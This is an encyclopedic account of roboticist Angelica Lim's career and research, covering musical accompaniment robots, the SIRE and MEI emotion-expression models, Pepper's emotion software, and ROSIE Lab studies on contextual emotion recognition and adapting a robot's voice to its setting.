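# Angelica Lim: career, research and public views, from Kyoto University to the ROSIE Lab

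## Career, posts and honours

Angelica Lim is a roboticist and computer scientist at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia, Canada, who builds machines that recognise and express emotion. Lim directs the university's ROSIE Lab and has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2025, a research post that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds under the country's national AI strategy. Before joining SFU, Lim completed a doctorate at Kyoto University and spent several years in Paris with the makers of Pepper, a humanoid robot for shops and homes.

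Most of Lim's machines are social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or facial expression. The wider field is affective computing, the study of machines that recognise, model or express emotion. "Affect" includes moods and feelings as well as emotions, according to Randall Anthony's *Focus on diversity reflects Canada's values*, a newspaper feature on Lim's work. Research in this field often refers to prosody, which is how words are spoken (pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality), and to modalities, which are channels of expression or perception such as voice, gesture, gait or music. A slumped walk and a flat, slow voice can express sadness in different modalities, and Lim has spent much of a career studying what such expressions have in common.

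### Vancouver to Kyoto

Lim earned a BSc in computing science at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in 2008, then an MSc (2012) and a PhD (2014) in informatics at Kyoto University, according to her SFU staff profile, *Angelica Lim*. At Kyoto she worked in Hiroshi Okuno's Speech Media Processing Lab, according to Robohub's *Angelica Lim*. Okuno specialised in robot audition, which involves getting robots to pick out and follow sounds through their own microphones. Tetsuya Ogata, the other senior colleague on the Kyoto work, had experience with neural networks that robots use to learn from their own movements. With Okuno and Ogata, Lim built robots that played music alongside people and, later, one that learned emotional expression from human caregivers.

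Lim continued to collaborate with Okuno after her degree. Their paper on a "recipe for empathy" came out in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2015, when she was already working in industry.

By then Lim was also explaining robots to the public, both on stage and as a journalist for *Automaton*, the robotics blog of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a 2012 TEDx talk in Kyoto, Lim argued that household robots lacked one thing, trust. Terranova, in *Angelica Lim Works at the Intersection of Functional and Social Robots*, summarises Lim's complaint that plenty of robots did useful jobs and plenty danced or sang, but very few were both useful and sociable. Lim's next employer was trying to sell robots that were both.

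### Aldebaran and SoftBank Robotics

Aldebaran, a Paris company later renamed SoftBank Robotics, made two well-known humanoids, NAO and Pepper. NAO is a knee-high walking robot that many universities use for research and teaching. Pepper, announced in June 2014, is a larger robot on wheels that can recognise basic human emotions. According to a speaker biography from Lim's time there, for the conference organiser FITC, more than 20,000 of the company's humanoids were in homes, stores and research labs across over 60 countries.

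In mid-2014 Terranova reported that Lim would leave for Aldebaran's AI Lab that August, but also that Lim had already developed behaviours for both NAO and Pepper. Lim probably did that work in an earlier job at the company, since Make's *Angelica Lim, Ph.D*, an author note beside an article of 29 May 2014, describes Lim as a former User Experience Manager at Aldebaran.

Lim's main period in Paris began in August 2014 and most likely ended in 2017 or the first weeks of 2018. A talk notice from Rutgers University's cognitive science centre (RuCCS), *Building Robots with Emotional Intelligence* (2018), lists four years at SoftBank Robotics as a Software Engineering Manager. Four full years from August 2014 would run to August 2018, but Lim was back in Canada by 13 March 2018, when a Simon Fraser University press release, *SFU helps close STEM gender gap through summer AI program*, named Lim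 as its contact in Computing Science. The four years either include the earlier job or are rounded up.

Accounts of Lim's job differ slightly. The Rutgers notice describes Lim as leading Pepper's emotion recognition team, while Simon Fraser University's *The Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy (ROSIE) Lab* refers to the "Emotion and Expressivity teams". The second description is broader because it covers what the robot displays as well as what it detects.

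### The return to SFU and the ROSIE Lab

Lim returned to SFU as an Assistant Professor of Professional Practice and is now an Associate Professor Practitioner, a title CIFAR shortens to "associate professor".

Lim chose Vancouver over California, where many of the start-ups are, and explained why in a CIFAR interview, *How Angelica Lim is building robots that understand us* (Brooks, 2026). One reason was to support other minorities in computing science and AI, which Lim thought fitted Canadian values of inclusivity. Another was SFU's strength in computer vision, which is useful because Lim's robots have to read faces and bodies. Lim also praised the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), the federal funding agency, for giving researchers freedom to explore.

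The Government of Canada's *Discovery Launch Supplements* record lists $25,000 for Lim from April 2019. NSERC gives this supplement to every early-career researcher who wins a first Discovery Grant, so it is more a sign of a new research programme than a distinction.

The lab dates from about the same time as the appointment. RuCCS listed Lim as the lab's director for a talk on 17 April 2018, so it was founded by then. ROSIE stands for Robots with Social Intelligence and Empathy, and the acronym is a tribute to Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*. Lim told Brooks that the character was appealing because it fitted into the household in a way the family found fun and acceptable. The lab has a similar aim, as Lim wants machines to learn how people naturally communicate so that people don't have to adapt to the machines.

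The lab divides its work into three areas: robots that interact naturally with people; software that helps robots understand what people do, think, feel and mean; and computer models of the human mind that draw on neuroscience, psychology and child development. One of the research questions it lists is "Could a robot understand all the different meanings of a smile?"

Lim's collaborators at SFU include Mo Chen, who runs the university's Multi-Agent Robotic Systems Lab and works on algorithms that let robots move safely around people. Chen worked with Lim and the student Payam Jome Yazdian on Gesture2Vec, a system that generates gestures to go with speech. Ö. Nilay Yalçın, whose background is in computational empathy, the simulation of empathic responses by a machine, collaborated on a 2024 paper about recognising emotion from context. Yasaman Etesam was the lead author of that paper. Paige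 Tuttösí led the work on fitting a robot's voice to its surroundings, and Emma Hughson was among the co-authors. Lim is listed last on every publication that CIFAR's *Angelica Lim* selects from the SFU years, as is usual in this field for the head of a laboratory.

The lab worked with Eldon Yellowhorn, a professor of Indigenous studies and archaeology, to develop web and robot applications for learning the Blackfoot language. Lim told Randall Anthony that a Blackfoot chatbot would need large general language models, specialised with a small amount of Blackfoot data. The hope was that a digital version would help teachers pass the language on.

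Lim is SFU's Rajan Family Scholar in Computing Science, a post named after Amyn Rajan, an SFU graduate and former owner of Simba Technologies, and Shein Rajan. According to Simon Fraser University's *Shaping a more inclusive future in tech* (2023), the family's gifts have helped Lim's lab build more diverse datasets of people interacting with robots. Lim justifies the expense by arguing that facial-expression software inherits the gaps in its training data, including racial ones. The same concern is part of Lim's interest in how children and adults, or people in Eastern and Western cultures, show emotion differently.

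### The CIFAR chair

CIFAR announced Lim's chair on 4 December 2025 as one of eleven new and renewed appointments. Brooks (2025) explains in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* that each chair brings five years of dedicated funding and an affiliation with one of Canada's three national AI institutes. Lim's institute is Amii, in Alberta. The same announcement included Chen's renewal, also through Amii.

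The attraction for Lim is being able to start work at once on an idea, for example about AI safety, because "I don't have to worry about writing my next grant", as Lim told Brooks two months later. Lim, who had sometimes given expert advice at EU level while living in Europe, also hoped that the chairs would advise on national policy. One project in preparation would study what happens in the brain when a person interacts with an AI, to give policymakers evidence about AI companions.

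### Honours

Lim has received awards from two research conferences, IROS (the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems) and HRI (the main conference on human-robot interaction). Others came from the university and the press.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best Paper Award in Entertainment Robots and Systems | IROS |
| 2014 | CITEC Award for Excellence in HRI Doctoral Research | HRI |
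| 2017 | "20 Leading Women in AI" | Forbes |
| 2018 | One of "five people building the AI future" | Forbes |
| 2021 | Excellence in Teaching Award | SFU School of Computing Science |
| 2022 | Best Paper Award on Cognitive Robotics | IROS |
| 2023 | Best Demo Award | HRI |
| 2025 | Excellence in Teaching Award | SFU |

CIFAR dates the first IROS prize to 2010, two years before Lim's master's degree, whereas the biography for a talk at the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC, *Multimodal and Socially Interactive Embodied AI*, gives 2011. CIFAR's list is more exact, naming each award separately with its year. The Spanish biography also credits Lim and the lab with an HRI prize in 2021, apparently for a late-breaking report, a short paper on recent results. The 2022 IROS prize went to Gesture2Vec, so Yazdian and Chen share it (IROS, 2022).

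The date of the first Forbes list comes from *Alumna on Forbes' List of Leading Women in AI Research*, a notice by Pourbahrami (2017) about Fei-Fei Li, another researcher on the list. Forbes included Lim in a second list the following year. Commenting on that list, Lim hoped that robots able to understand speech, gesture and expression would help people become "the social animals we are" again instead of "isolated phone drones", as quoted in Simon Fraser University's *Forbes names computing science professor one of five people building our AI* (2018). Magazine lists measure public profile, so the conference prizes are better evidence of what other roboticists think of the research.

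### Teaching and outreach

Teaching is a large part of Lim's career, alongside prize-winning research. Lim teaches introductory programming to more than 200 students a term, as well as artificial intelligence and affective computing, and has chaired the undergraduate programme committee. Simon Fraser University's *SFU CS faculty Angelica Lim honoured with 2025 Excellence in Teaching Award* (2026) describes classes full of live coding and mock exams. In a redesigned upper-level writing course, Lim asks students what they would do if told to add AI to the university's admissions software. Lim also created the SFU Computer Science Teaching Toolkit, which high school teachers across Canada now use.

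Lim's best-known outreach project is Invent the Future, a summer AI programme she founded and directed. It began in 2018 in partnership with AI4ALL, a non-profit that works to diversify the field. SFU was the only Canadian university among the six in AI4ALL's official rollout that year. The first students worked with a Pepper robot that SoftBank Robotics had donated, Vancouver Is Awesome (2018) reported. By 2023 the programme had taught 138 young women and non-binary students in Grades 9 to 12, according to Simon Fraser University's *Invent the Future*. It has since become independent of AI4ALL, and in 2024 it added a week-long version for Grades 6 to 9.

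Lim has continued to speak to general audiences, with talks at TEDx and the South by Southwest festival, and hosted a television documentary on robotics in 2015. In March 2026, Princeton University Press published *Python Practice Lab*, a textbook Lim wrote with Victor Cheung, a lecturer in computing science at SFU. Readers learn to program by writing small chatbots, and the exercises use text instead of the usual mathematics, according to Ingram Academic's *Python Practice Lab* (2026). The book also replaces the single-letter variable names common in programming exercises with names a beginner can read.

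## Kyoto research: robots that play music and learn to express emotion

Lim's research at Kyoto began with the problem that musicians often have nobody to practise duets with. Music robots of the time could play from a score, but they did not adjust their tempo to the human player. Lim worked first on timing and then on expression.

### A robot that follows a flutist

In *Robot musical accompaniment*, Lim, Mizumoto and colleagues (2010) presented a humanoid that accompanies a human flutist on the theremin, an electronic instrument with one antenna for pitch and one for volume. The player moves a hand nearer to or further from each antenna without touching it, so a robot needs only arms that move accurately. The group could therefore move its playing system between robots without building special hardware, as Mizumoto, Lim and colleagues (2011) explain in *Co-player robot that plays the music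 with humans in an ensemble*. The project won Lim's first IROS prize.

In the duet, the flutist leads and the robot follows. Human players follow each other partly by watching, so Lim's group defined three visual cues that a flutist gives to signal the start, the end and changes of tempo. The robot combines these cues with onset detection, which finds when notes begin. Software that relies on sound alone can work out a new tempo only from notes already played, so the gestures serve as a second source of evidence about the beat.

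With both kinds of input, the robot could start and stop with the flutist and detect a change of tempo within half a second, or one beat at 120 beats a minute. *Musical Robot Co-Player* (Lim, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2011), a journal version published a year later, reported detection rates of over 83% for the three types of cue. By then the robot could sing as well as play under the flutist's lead. These were initial experiments, and at a rate of 83% the robot still missed about one cue in six. A missed tempo cue might do little harm if the onsets soon correct the error, but a missed start cue leaves the flutist playing alone.

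The group soon tried other instruments. Itohara, Otsuka, Lim and colleagues combined sight and sound to follow guitarists, whose beat patterns are more complex, in *A multimodal tempo and beat-tracking system*. Researchers are still studying flutists' cues. *Predicting Flutist Onset Timing in Duet Performance* (2025) describes the precise relationship between players' gestures, their breathing and the first note as under-explored. More recently, Choi, Nam and colleagues used a camera to read a player's head movements and predict when the first note should sound, in *Playing Together with a Semi-Automated Robotic Flute*.

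### Copying a human performance

An accompanist can sound mechanical even when it keeps perfect time. In *Programming by Playing and Approaches for Expressive Robot Performances*, Lim, Mizumoto and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, having the robot imitate a human player. The robot recorded a flutist through its own microphone, then replayed the piece on the theremin with the same timing and dynamics.

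Ordinary transcription stores one pitch and one volume for each note. This works for the piano, but a flutist can swell in the middle of a note, bend its pitch or add vibrato, and all of that disappears. The Kyoto group instead stored the performance as two continuous curves, using a model from the researcher Christopher Raphael:

s(t) = a(t) · sin(2π · f(t) · t)

Here s(t) is the sound signal at time t, a(t) is its amplitude, or loudness, and f(t) is its frequency, or pitch. A sharply attacked note appears as a sudden rise and fall in a(t), and vibrato as a ripple in f(t). The model leaves out tone colour because it produces a pure sine wave.

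Before the robot played, the software had to adapt the curves to the instrument and the robot. It reduced the noise of the robot's fan by 24 decibels. During rests it set the pitch to that of the next note, as a thereminist would to prepare, and it removed any change too quick for the robot's arm. In informal listening tests, the group found that the resulting "Clair de Lune" sounded more natural than a version played from the score. Little of the vibrato remained, because the robot could handle only three new targets a second and vibrato needs at least five cycles a second.

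A larger limitation of imitation is that a human must play every piece first. To play an unfamiliar score sadly, a robot needs a description of sadness that does not depend on any one piece.

### SIRE: an emotion as four numbers

Psychologists had long speculated that an emotion has the same underlying "code" in speech, movement and music. In *Towards expressive musical robots* (January 2012), Lim, Ogata and Okuno applied this idea to robots. They reviewed earlier findings on emotional speech, gesture and music, and concluded that the most important features fell into four groups: speed, intensity, regularity and extent. Their model, SIRE, also called DESIRE ("description of emotion through" the four parameters), describes an emotional expression by giving each parameter a number from 0 to 1.

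| Parameter | Meaning | In the voice | In gesture | On the theremin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (S) | Slow or fast | Syllable rate | Arm velocity | Tempo |
| Intensity (I) | Gradual or abrupt | How quickly the voice starts | Arm acceleration | How quickly a note starts |
| Regularity (R) | Smooth or rough | Jitter, a slight unsteadiness in the voice | How far the arms are out of step | How far notes stray from the beat |
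| Extent (E) | Small or large | Pitch range | Size of the gesture | Maximum volume |

Two layers of mapping turn the numbers into robot commands. The hardware-independent layer converts them into features that people perceive, so a high S means fast speech, quick gestures or a brisk tempo on any robot. The hardware-specific layer converts those features into commands for a particular machine. For NAO, the researchers capped arm speed so that the robot would not fall over after a violent gesture, and set the slowest movement just above stillness. A value of 1 therefore stands for the most that a robot can safely do, which differs between robots.

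To test the model, the researchers measured the numbers in a human expression and used them to generate a robot's expression in another modality. If raters saw the same emotion in both, it had transferred with the numbers. Raters always chose among happiness, sadness, anger and fear, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

#### Gesture to voice

The pilot experiment used only speed, intensity and extent. Four Kyoto students, none of them professional actors, performed each emotion in front of a Kinect depth camera, with the help of scenarios such as having just won the lottery. The software measured the speed and acceleration of their hands and how far apart their hands were. It passed these values to a synthetic opera singer, which spoke through the humanoid robot HRP-2, saying a neutral sentence about going to the store. Online raters watched 16 videos of the students and 16 of the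 robot, and each video received about nine ratings.

Happiness came across well, with 53% of raters choosing it for the students' happy gestures and 58% for the robot voice made from the same numbers. The mistakes were also similar, with 22% choosing anger for the gestures and 20% for the voice. Lim and colleagues cared about the similar mistakes because a gesture that looks half angry should produce a voice that sounds half angry.

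Sadness and anger also transferred at better than chance, but fear did not, although raters had recognised it well in the students' gestures. To show fear, the students had pulled back in sporadic movements, some with their arms clutched to their chests. Speed, intensity and extent cannot describe how uneven those movements were, which was one reason for adding regularity to the later experiments. The students' posture, which SIRE does not represent, may also have mattered.

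#### Voice to gesture

The next experiment used all four parameters and went in the opposite direction, from voice to gesture. It used 16 recordings of German actors speaking the same sentence, taken from a Berlin database of emotional speech. The researchers chose recordings whose emotion at least 80% of German listeners had recognised. For each recording, a simulated NAO on a projector screen repeatedly stretched out both arms in a manner set by the voice. All 20 raters were Japanese men at Kyoto University's informatics school.

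They recognised all four emotions at rates above chance, even though the robot made only one type of gesture. Happiness was hard to tell from anger, partly because NAO's head faced straight ahead without moving. In related work, raters saw anger significantly more often in a robot with a still head than in one whose head moved.

#### Voice to theremin

In the last experiment, NAO played the theremin, using eight of the German recordings. It repeated a single pitch in notes of equal length so that no major or minor melody could influence the 34 online raters. More than a third of them had no musical experience.

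Here the model conveyed sadness and fear, but not happiness or anger. The table below gives the numbers used for each emotion and the share of raters who recognised it. Where two percentages appear, the first is from Lim and colleagues' discussion and the second is from their results table.

| Emotion | S | I | R | E | Human voice | Robot gesture | Robot theremin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
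| Happiness | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 43% | 62% | 6% |
| Sadness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 95% | 76% | 62% or 76% |
| Anger | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 95% | 86% | 27% |
| Fear | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 33% | 65% or 43% | 53% |

For sadness, the actor's voice was slow, so speed (S) was only 0.12, while intensity was 0.44, regularity 0.72 and extent 0.42. On NAO's arms, these values produced slow gestures of moderate size, which 76% of raters called sad. On the theremin, they produced slow notes of moderate volume, and 62% heard sadness. Fear has a similar extent, 0.37, but its speed is 0.95, its intensity is at the maximum and its regularity is 0.13, so the movements or notes are fast, abrupt and uneven.

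Happiness and anger have almost the same speed and extent. They differ only in intensity and regularity, which helps explain why raters confused the two in NAO's gestures.

The theremin also made both emotions harder to convey. It has an eerie sound, familiar from horror and science fiction films, and its notes blur together when a player changes them quickly. Across all the performances, whatever the intended emotion, raters chose sadness 34% of the time, fear 32%, anger 19% and happiness 16%. The successes are therefore a little less impressive, since 34% is a fairer baseline for the sadness result than the chance level of 25%. The result is still well above 34%, but Lim and colleagues called the voice-to-music test inconclusive and wanted to repeat it on an instrument such as the piano.

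All three experiments have other limits. Actors tend to produce extreme versions of an emotion, so results with their voices may not hold for everyday speech. Raters had to pick one of four emotions and could not answer "none of these" or "impatient". Lim and colleagues defended this format by citing earlier evidence that free descriptions give similar results. The groups of raters were small, and one was all men from a single school. The values in the table come from individual examples on which raters agreed, so they are not averages for happiness or fear in general. Lim and colleagues described the study as exploratory. Its evidence for a shared code is good for voice and gesture but much weaker for music.

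### MEI: learning expression from caregivers

In the SIRE experiments, the researchers took the numbers from recordings already labelled by emotion. Infants have no such labels, and Lim wanted to know how they could learn the code without them. The next robot was called MEI, for "multimodal emotional intelligence", as was Lim's 2014 thesis.

MEI belongs to developmental robotics, in which researchers build robots that learn abilities through experience, modelling the process on child development. Researchers in the field also use robots to test theories about people and animals. In *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers*, Lim and Okuno (2015) based MEI on one such theory, social constructivism about emotion, which holds that people learn emotional behaviour through experience. A rival view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, treats a few basic emotions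 and their expressions as part of human biology.

#### Flourishing, distress and baby talk

To give the robot something to express, Lim first borrowed a definition from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who describes emotion as the expression of flourishing or distress in the mind and body. In *Robots grow up* (2016), a Robohub essay for general readers, Lim explained how this could apply to a robot. It flourishes when its battery, motors and other parts are in working order and its core temperature is normal. It is in distress when its battery runs low, a motor or processor overheats, or noise or bright light overwhelms its sensors. Lim compared these two states to those of a well-fed, rested baby and a hungry or wet one.

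The second ingredient was motherese, the exaggerated, melodic speech that caregivers use with infants. Until about three months, infants mostly hear comforting voices, with vocal patterns similar to sadness. Praise, which sounds like happiness, begins at around six months. At nine months, when many infants start to crawl, caregivers more often use prohibitions, which sound similar to anger. A baby who regularly hears a slow, falling voice while in distress could learn to connect the two, and Lim proposed that a robot could do the same.

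MEI's design is loosely based on two systems in the brain, the mirror system and the insula. The mirror system responds both when an animal acts and when it perceives another doing the same thing. MEI's version matches the robot's voice and movements to the dynamics of the caregiver's voice in real time. The insula is involved in sensing the state of the body. MEI's artificial insula uses readings such as battery level and temperature to produce a basic "gut feeling" of flourishing or distress.

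During training, a caregiver talks to the robot, and the software describes the voice in SIRE terms and adds the result to a statistical model for the robot's current physical state. Over many interactions, the "distress" model comes to represent the kinds of voice the robot heard while in distress, and the "flourishing" model the kinds it heard while all was well. The robot can then check which model a new voice fits better, or use one of them to choose how to speak and move.

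The caregiver's behaviour therefore shapes how the robot expresses emotion. In Lim's example, a caregiver who says "poor robot" slowly and sorrowfully teaches MEI to show distress through a slow voice and slow movements, while one who scolds it for the same fault teaches it to show distress intensely and abruptly, as if angry. Lim suggested that calm and boisterous caregivers might produce robots with different styles of happiness, but proposed this as a future experiment.

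#### What MEI learned

In the main test, caregivers spoke to the robot in comforting and approving motherese. When MEI then heard unfamiliar emotional voices, it associated happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and sad voices with distress 84% of the time. Guessing between the two states would give about 50%. A robot trained on "attention bids", the calls that adults use to get a baby's attention, could also recognise fear in adult voices. No earlier system had recognised adult emotional voices after training on motherese alone.

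In separate experiments, Lim and Okuno (2014, *The MEI Robot*) tested whether a model trained only on voices could recognise emotion from data on how people walk. It recognised happiness, sadness and fear. When people watched MEI speak, gesture and walk, the robot reliably conveyed only happiness and sadness. Anger is not listed among the emotions recognised or reliably conveyed.

By this time the R in SIRE stood for "irregularity" instead of "regularity". This matters when comparing the papers, because a high R should now mean a rough expression. The sad voice of 2012, which had a regularity of 0.72, would presumably have a low irregularity.

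These results show that a fairly simple learner can learn about adult emotion from baby talk without anyone labelling the voices "happy" or "sad". It needs only a body that can be in a good or bad state and caregivers who respond consistently to that state. This gives the constructivists some support because it shows that such learning could work, but not that infants learn this way or that they start with nothing.

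MEI's designers chose speed, intensity, irregularity and extent as the features it would use, and built in the mapping between a fast voice and a fast walk. The robot learned which patterns go with which state, but much of its ability to move from voice to gait came from the built-in mapping. All of MEI's results are therefore compatible with the view that evolution equips infants with a similar mapping.

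The experiments also do not show whether the robot felt anything. Lim's essay lists five components that many researchers include in an emotion: expression, physiological state, subjective feeling, cognitive processing and action. MEI has expressions, and its battery and temperature readings serve as a physiological state. None of the tests measured subjective feeling, and a robot without it could achieve the same 90% success rate in matching voices to states. Lim nevertheless saw the design as an early step towards emotions that emerge from experience instead of fixed rules, and she later explored machine empathy with Yalçın in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026).

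Lim's practical aim for such robots was more modest. A robot with a low battery could walk sluggishly, so its owner would understand the problem without having to decipher lights and beeps.

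## Pepper and the ROSIE Lab: machines that read people and adjust to them

At SoftBank Robotics, Lim could try out emotion research on Pepper, a robot that the public would meet. Pepper is 1.2 metres tall and has 20 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), according to *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022). The company built the robot, and Lim led the teams that worked on emotion recognition and expressive behaviour. Because many people contributed to Pepper, the papers Lim co-wrote are a better guide to Lim's own part in it than the robot itself.

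### Emotion on Pepper

Pepper's emotion software analysed people's faces and voices. Pepper's own face does not move, so the robot expresses emotion through body movements, the colour of its eye lights and its tone of voice.

*EmoACT* (2025) used Pepper's built-in software to track people's gaze and distance, but found its emotion detection too inaccurate and sent the camera images to a separate program instead.

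Many researchers who design expressive movements describe the intended emotion on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how active or calm it is). *Sound-Based Recognition of Touch Gestures and Emotions for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), another Pepper study, places happiness at high arousal and positive valence, anger and fear at high arousal and negative valence, sadness at low arousal and negative valence, and comfort at low arousal and positive valence. Unlike these scales, which describe the emotion itself, Lim's Kyoto model, SIRE, describes the form of an expression.

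Marmpena, Lim and Dahl had people rate the valence and arousal of Pepper's animations. Raters found arousal easier to judge than valence, according to *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (2025). Their ratings of calmer animations were often ambiguous or close to neutral in valence. The result fits Lim's earlier experiments, in which raters confused happiness with anger in NAO's gestures. Both emotions are high in arousal, so a robot with a still face can convey excitement without making clear whether it is happy or angry.

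*Data-driven emotional body language generation for social robotics* (2022) extended this kind of test to software-generated movements. Participants watched a physical Pepper and set three sliders, from "displeased" to "pleased", "inactive" to "active" and "submissive" to "dominant". The dominance scale helps separate anger from fear, which are close together on the other two.

A robot in a shop also needs to notice when someone is losing interest. For *UE-HRI* (2017), Ben-Youssef, Clavel and colleagues recorded spontaneous conversations between Pepper and people in a public space. Recording began automatically when the robot detected someone. Of these conversations, 54 are free to download, each 4 to 15 minutes long. Three of the six authors, including Lim, worked at SoftBank Robotics, and the other three worked at the engineering school Télécom ParisTech.

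The dataset includes video, sound, sonar and laser readings, with labels for signs of disengagement. The Télécom researchers later used it without Lim to train neural networks to detect falling engagement (Ben-Youssef, Varni and colleagues, 2020, *On-the-fly Detection of User Engagement Decrease in Spontaneous Human-Robot Interaction*). They studied people's distance from the robot, gaze, head movements, facial expressions and speech. The labels only record whether someone was disengaging, so a robot cannot learn from them to tell mild interest from fascination.

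### Reading emotion from a whole scene

Software that reads emotion from faces can misread people who smile when they are nervous or keep a straight face when they are upset. *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models* (Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues, 2024), a paper from SFU, cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others on the difficulty of inferring emotion from facial movements. Human observers also use the rest of the scene to judge emotion, and Lim's group wanted software to do the same.

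The researchers used EMOTIC, a collection of 18,316 photographs in which raters labelled 23,788 people with any of 26 emotion categories. The faces of about a quarter of these people are not visible. The software has to produce the same labels as the raters.

#### From photograph to label

The group compared two methods. The first turns the photograph into a written description and gives that description to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The second gives the photograph directly to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and answers in text.

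One of the photographs shows an elderly woman with an animal. For the first method, the group's captioning system, NarraCap, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. NarraCap builds the caption in four steps:

1. **Who:** it crops the woman from the photograph and picks the best of eight descriptions of age and gender, "elderly woman".
2. **What:** it compares the whole image with 848 actions and picks "petting an animal (not a cat)", a phrase from a standard list of actions.
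3. **How:** it compares the crop with 889 physical signals taken from a guide for fiction writers, and adds that she is caretaking.
4. **Where:** it compares the image with 224 settings and picks a nursing home.

GPT-4 then received the caption and the 26 categories. It returned eight labels: affection, engagement, happiness, peace, pleasure, confidence, sensitivity and sympathy. The raters had chosen anticipation, excitement, happiness, pleasure and sympathy. GPT-4 matched three of their five labels and added five others.

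In the second method, the group fine-tuned LLaVA, an open-source vision-language model, on EMOTIC photographs. For the same woman, the model gave five labels, happiness, pleasure, affection, sympathy and anticipation, and four of them matched the raters' five.

The usual score for such answers combines precision (P), the share of the software's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of the raters' labels that it finds:

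F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For this photograph, GPT-4's answer has an F1 of 46% and LLaVA's has 80%. Scores over the whole test set were much lower.

| Method | EMOTIC data used for training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, weighted by frequency | None | 17.0% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| NarraCap and GPT-4 | None | 25.5% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Vision, simple prompt | None | 29.1% | 27.5% | 26.1% |
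| GPT-4 Vision, given definitions and asked for six labels | None | 37.5% | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Older EMOTIC system | Training set | 25.0% | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA | Training set | 54.3% | 16.8% | 22.7% |
| LLaVA | Validation set, with labels also shuffled | 38.7% | 39.5% | 36.8% |

LLaVA's best score is clearly higher than the older system's, but the comparison is not quite even. One person labelled each photograph in the training set, compared with five in the validation set and three in the test set. The researchers pooled the raters' answers, so each person pictured had an average of 2.0 labels in the training set, 6.2 in the validation set and 4.4 in the test set. LLaVA learned from the training set to give few labels and scored below the older system, so some of its later gain came from data with more labels per person.

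Even so, vision-language models needed little or no special training to do well. GPT-4 Vision beat the older system without any, and LLaVA reached 33.9% after fine-tuning on only 100 photographs. Nobody outside the companies or teams that trained these models can be sure that the test photographs were not in the training data. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

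Xenos, Foteinopoulou and colleagues (2024) also used this approach in *VLLMs Provide Better Context for Emotion Understanding Through Common Sense Reasoning*. They had a vision-language model describe a person's apparent emotion in context, then trained a second system on the description and the image together.

#### How far context helps

To test which parts of a scene mattered, Etesam and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from the NarraCap captions. Removing the action lowered F1 by 6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the setting and only 0.2 for the physical signals. This supports the case for context, although NarraCap often chose the wrong physical signals, reporting in one case that a girl hugging a dog in a pet shop was gripping her own throat.

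Context can mislead software too. Used alone, CLIP labelled a woman on a beach as embarrassed, apparently because it associated bare skin with embarrassment. It also associated raised arms with surprise and fear, which is unreliable on a ski slope or at a football match.

The larger problem is that context improves guesses about how a person appears to feel, which may differ from how they actually feel. Etesam and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to recognise "apparent emotion". Nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with the raters. The raters did not fully agree with each other, as the growing number of labels shows. The study did not compare raters from different cultures, so it doesn't show whether people elsewhere would choose the same labels.

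A robot should treat such a system's output as a guess. If someone looks upset, the robot could ask what is wrong before acting on the label.

### Fitting the voice to the place and the listener

People change more than how loudly they speak when they move from a quiet restaurant to a nightclub. In *Read the Room* (2022), Tuttösí, Hughson and colleagues tested whether a robot should do the same. They presented the work at a workshop that year and published it in conference proceedings in 2023, according to Tuttösí's doctoral thesis, *I Know You're Listening* (2025).

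The researchers needed recordings of people adapting to noise, but without the noise. They asked eight female students with experience in theatre, improvisation or customer service to play waiters and diners over Zoom. The students saw a suitable background and heard the sounds of one of six venues through headphones, so their microphones recorded clean speech. After 12 listeners checked the 837 recorded utterances, 685 remained.

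A clustering algorithm sorted the utterances into three styles: calm, exciting and loud. The researchers matched the calm style to Pepper's built-in neutral voice and the exciting one to its joyful voice. Pepper had no voice like the loud style, so they raised the pitch of its slow "didactic" voice. They called the result "Lombard", after the Lombard effect, in which people involuntarily raise their vocal effort in background noise.

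Pepper then played a waiter for 120 students in a university theatre, with projected images, lighting and music to suggest each venue. Its volume stayed constant. In the fine-dining scene, 60 students preferred the neutral voice, 33 the joyful and 27 the Lombard. In the nightclub, 58 preferred the joyful voice, 36 the Lombard and 26 the neutral. The students also rated the joyful voice as more socially appropriate in the nightclub, at 5.46 out of 7 compared with 3.88 for the neutral voice.

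The Lombard voice was the closest to how people had spoken in the nightclub recordings, but the joyful voice did better. One reason may be that Pepper's software allowed only a crude imitation of Lombard speech, which one participant called "robotic sounding but louder". The study shows that people notice whether a voice suits its surroundings, but it did not test a robot that could choose its own voice, because the researchers chose the voices in advance and an operator controlled the robot.

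*EmojiVoice* (2025) is a free toolkit that lets developers use emojis as prompts to vary a robot's tone as it speaks, since even a suitable voice can become tiresome if it stays the same through a long story. It is based on Matcha-TTS, a text-to-speech system the lab also used for its work on second-language listeners.

#### "Pill" or "peel"?

Many French speakers struggle to distinguish the English words "pill" and "peel". The words differ mainly in vowel quality, but the tense vowel in "peel" also tends to last longer than the lax one in "pill". In *Mmm whatcha say* (2024), Tuttösí, Yeung and colleagues investigated how the speed of the surrounding words affects which word people hear.

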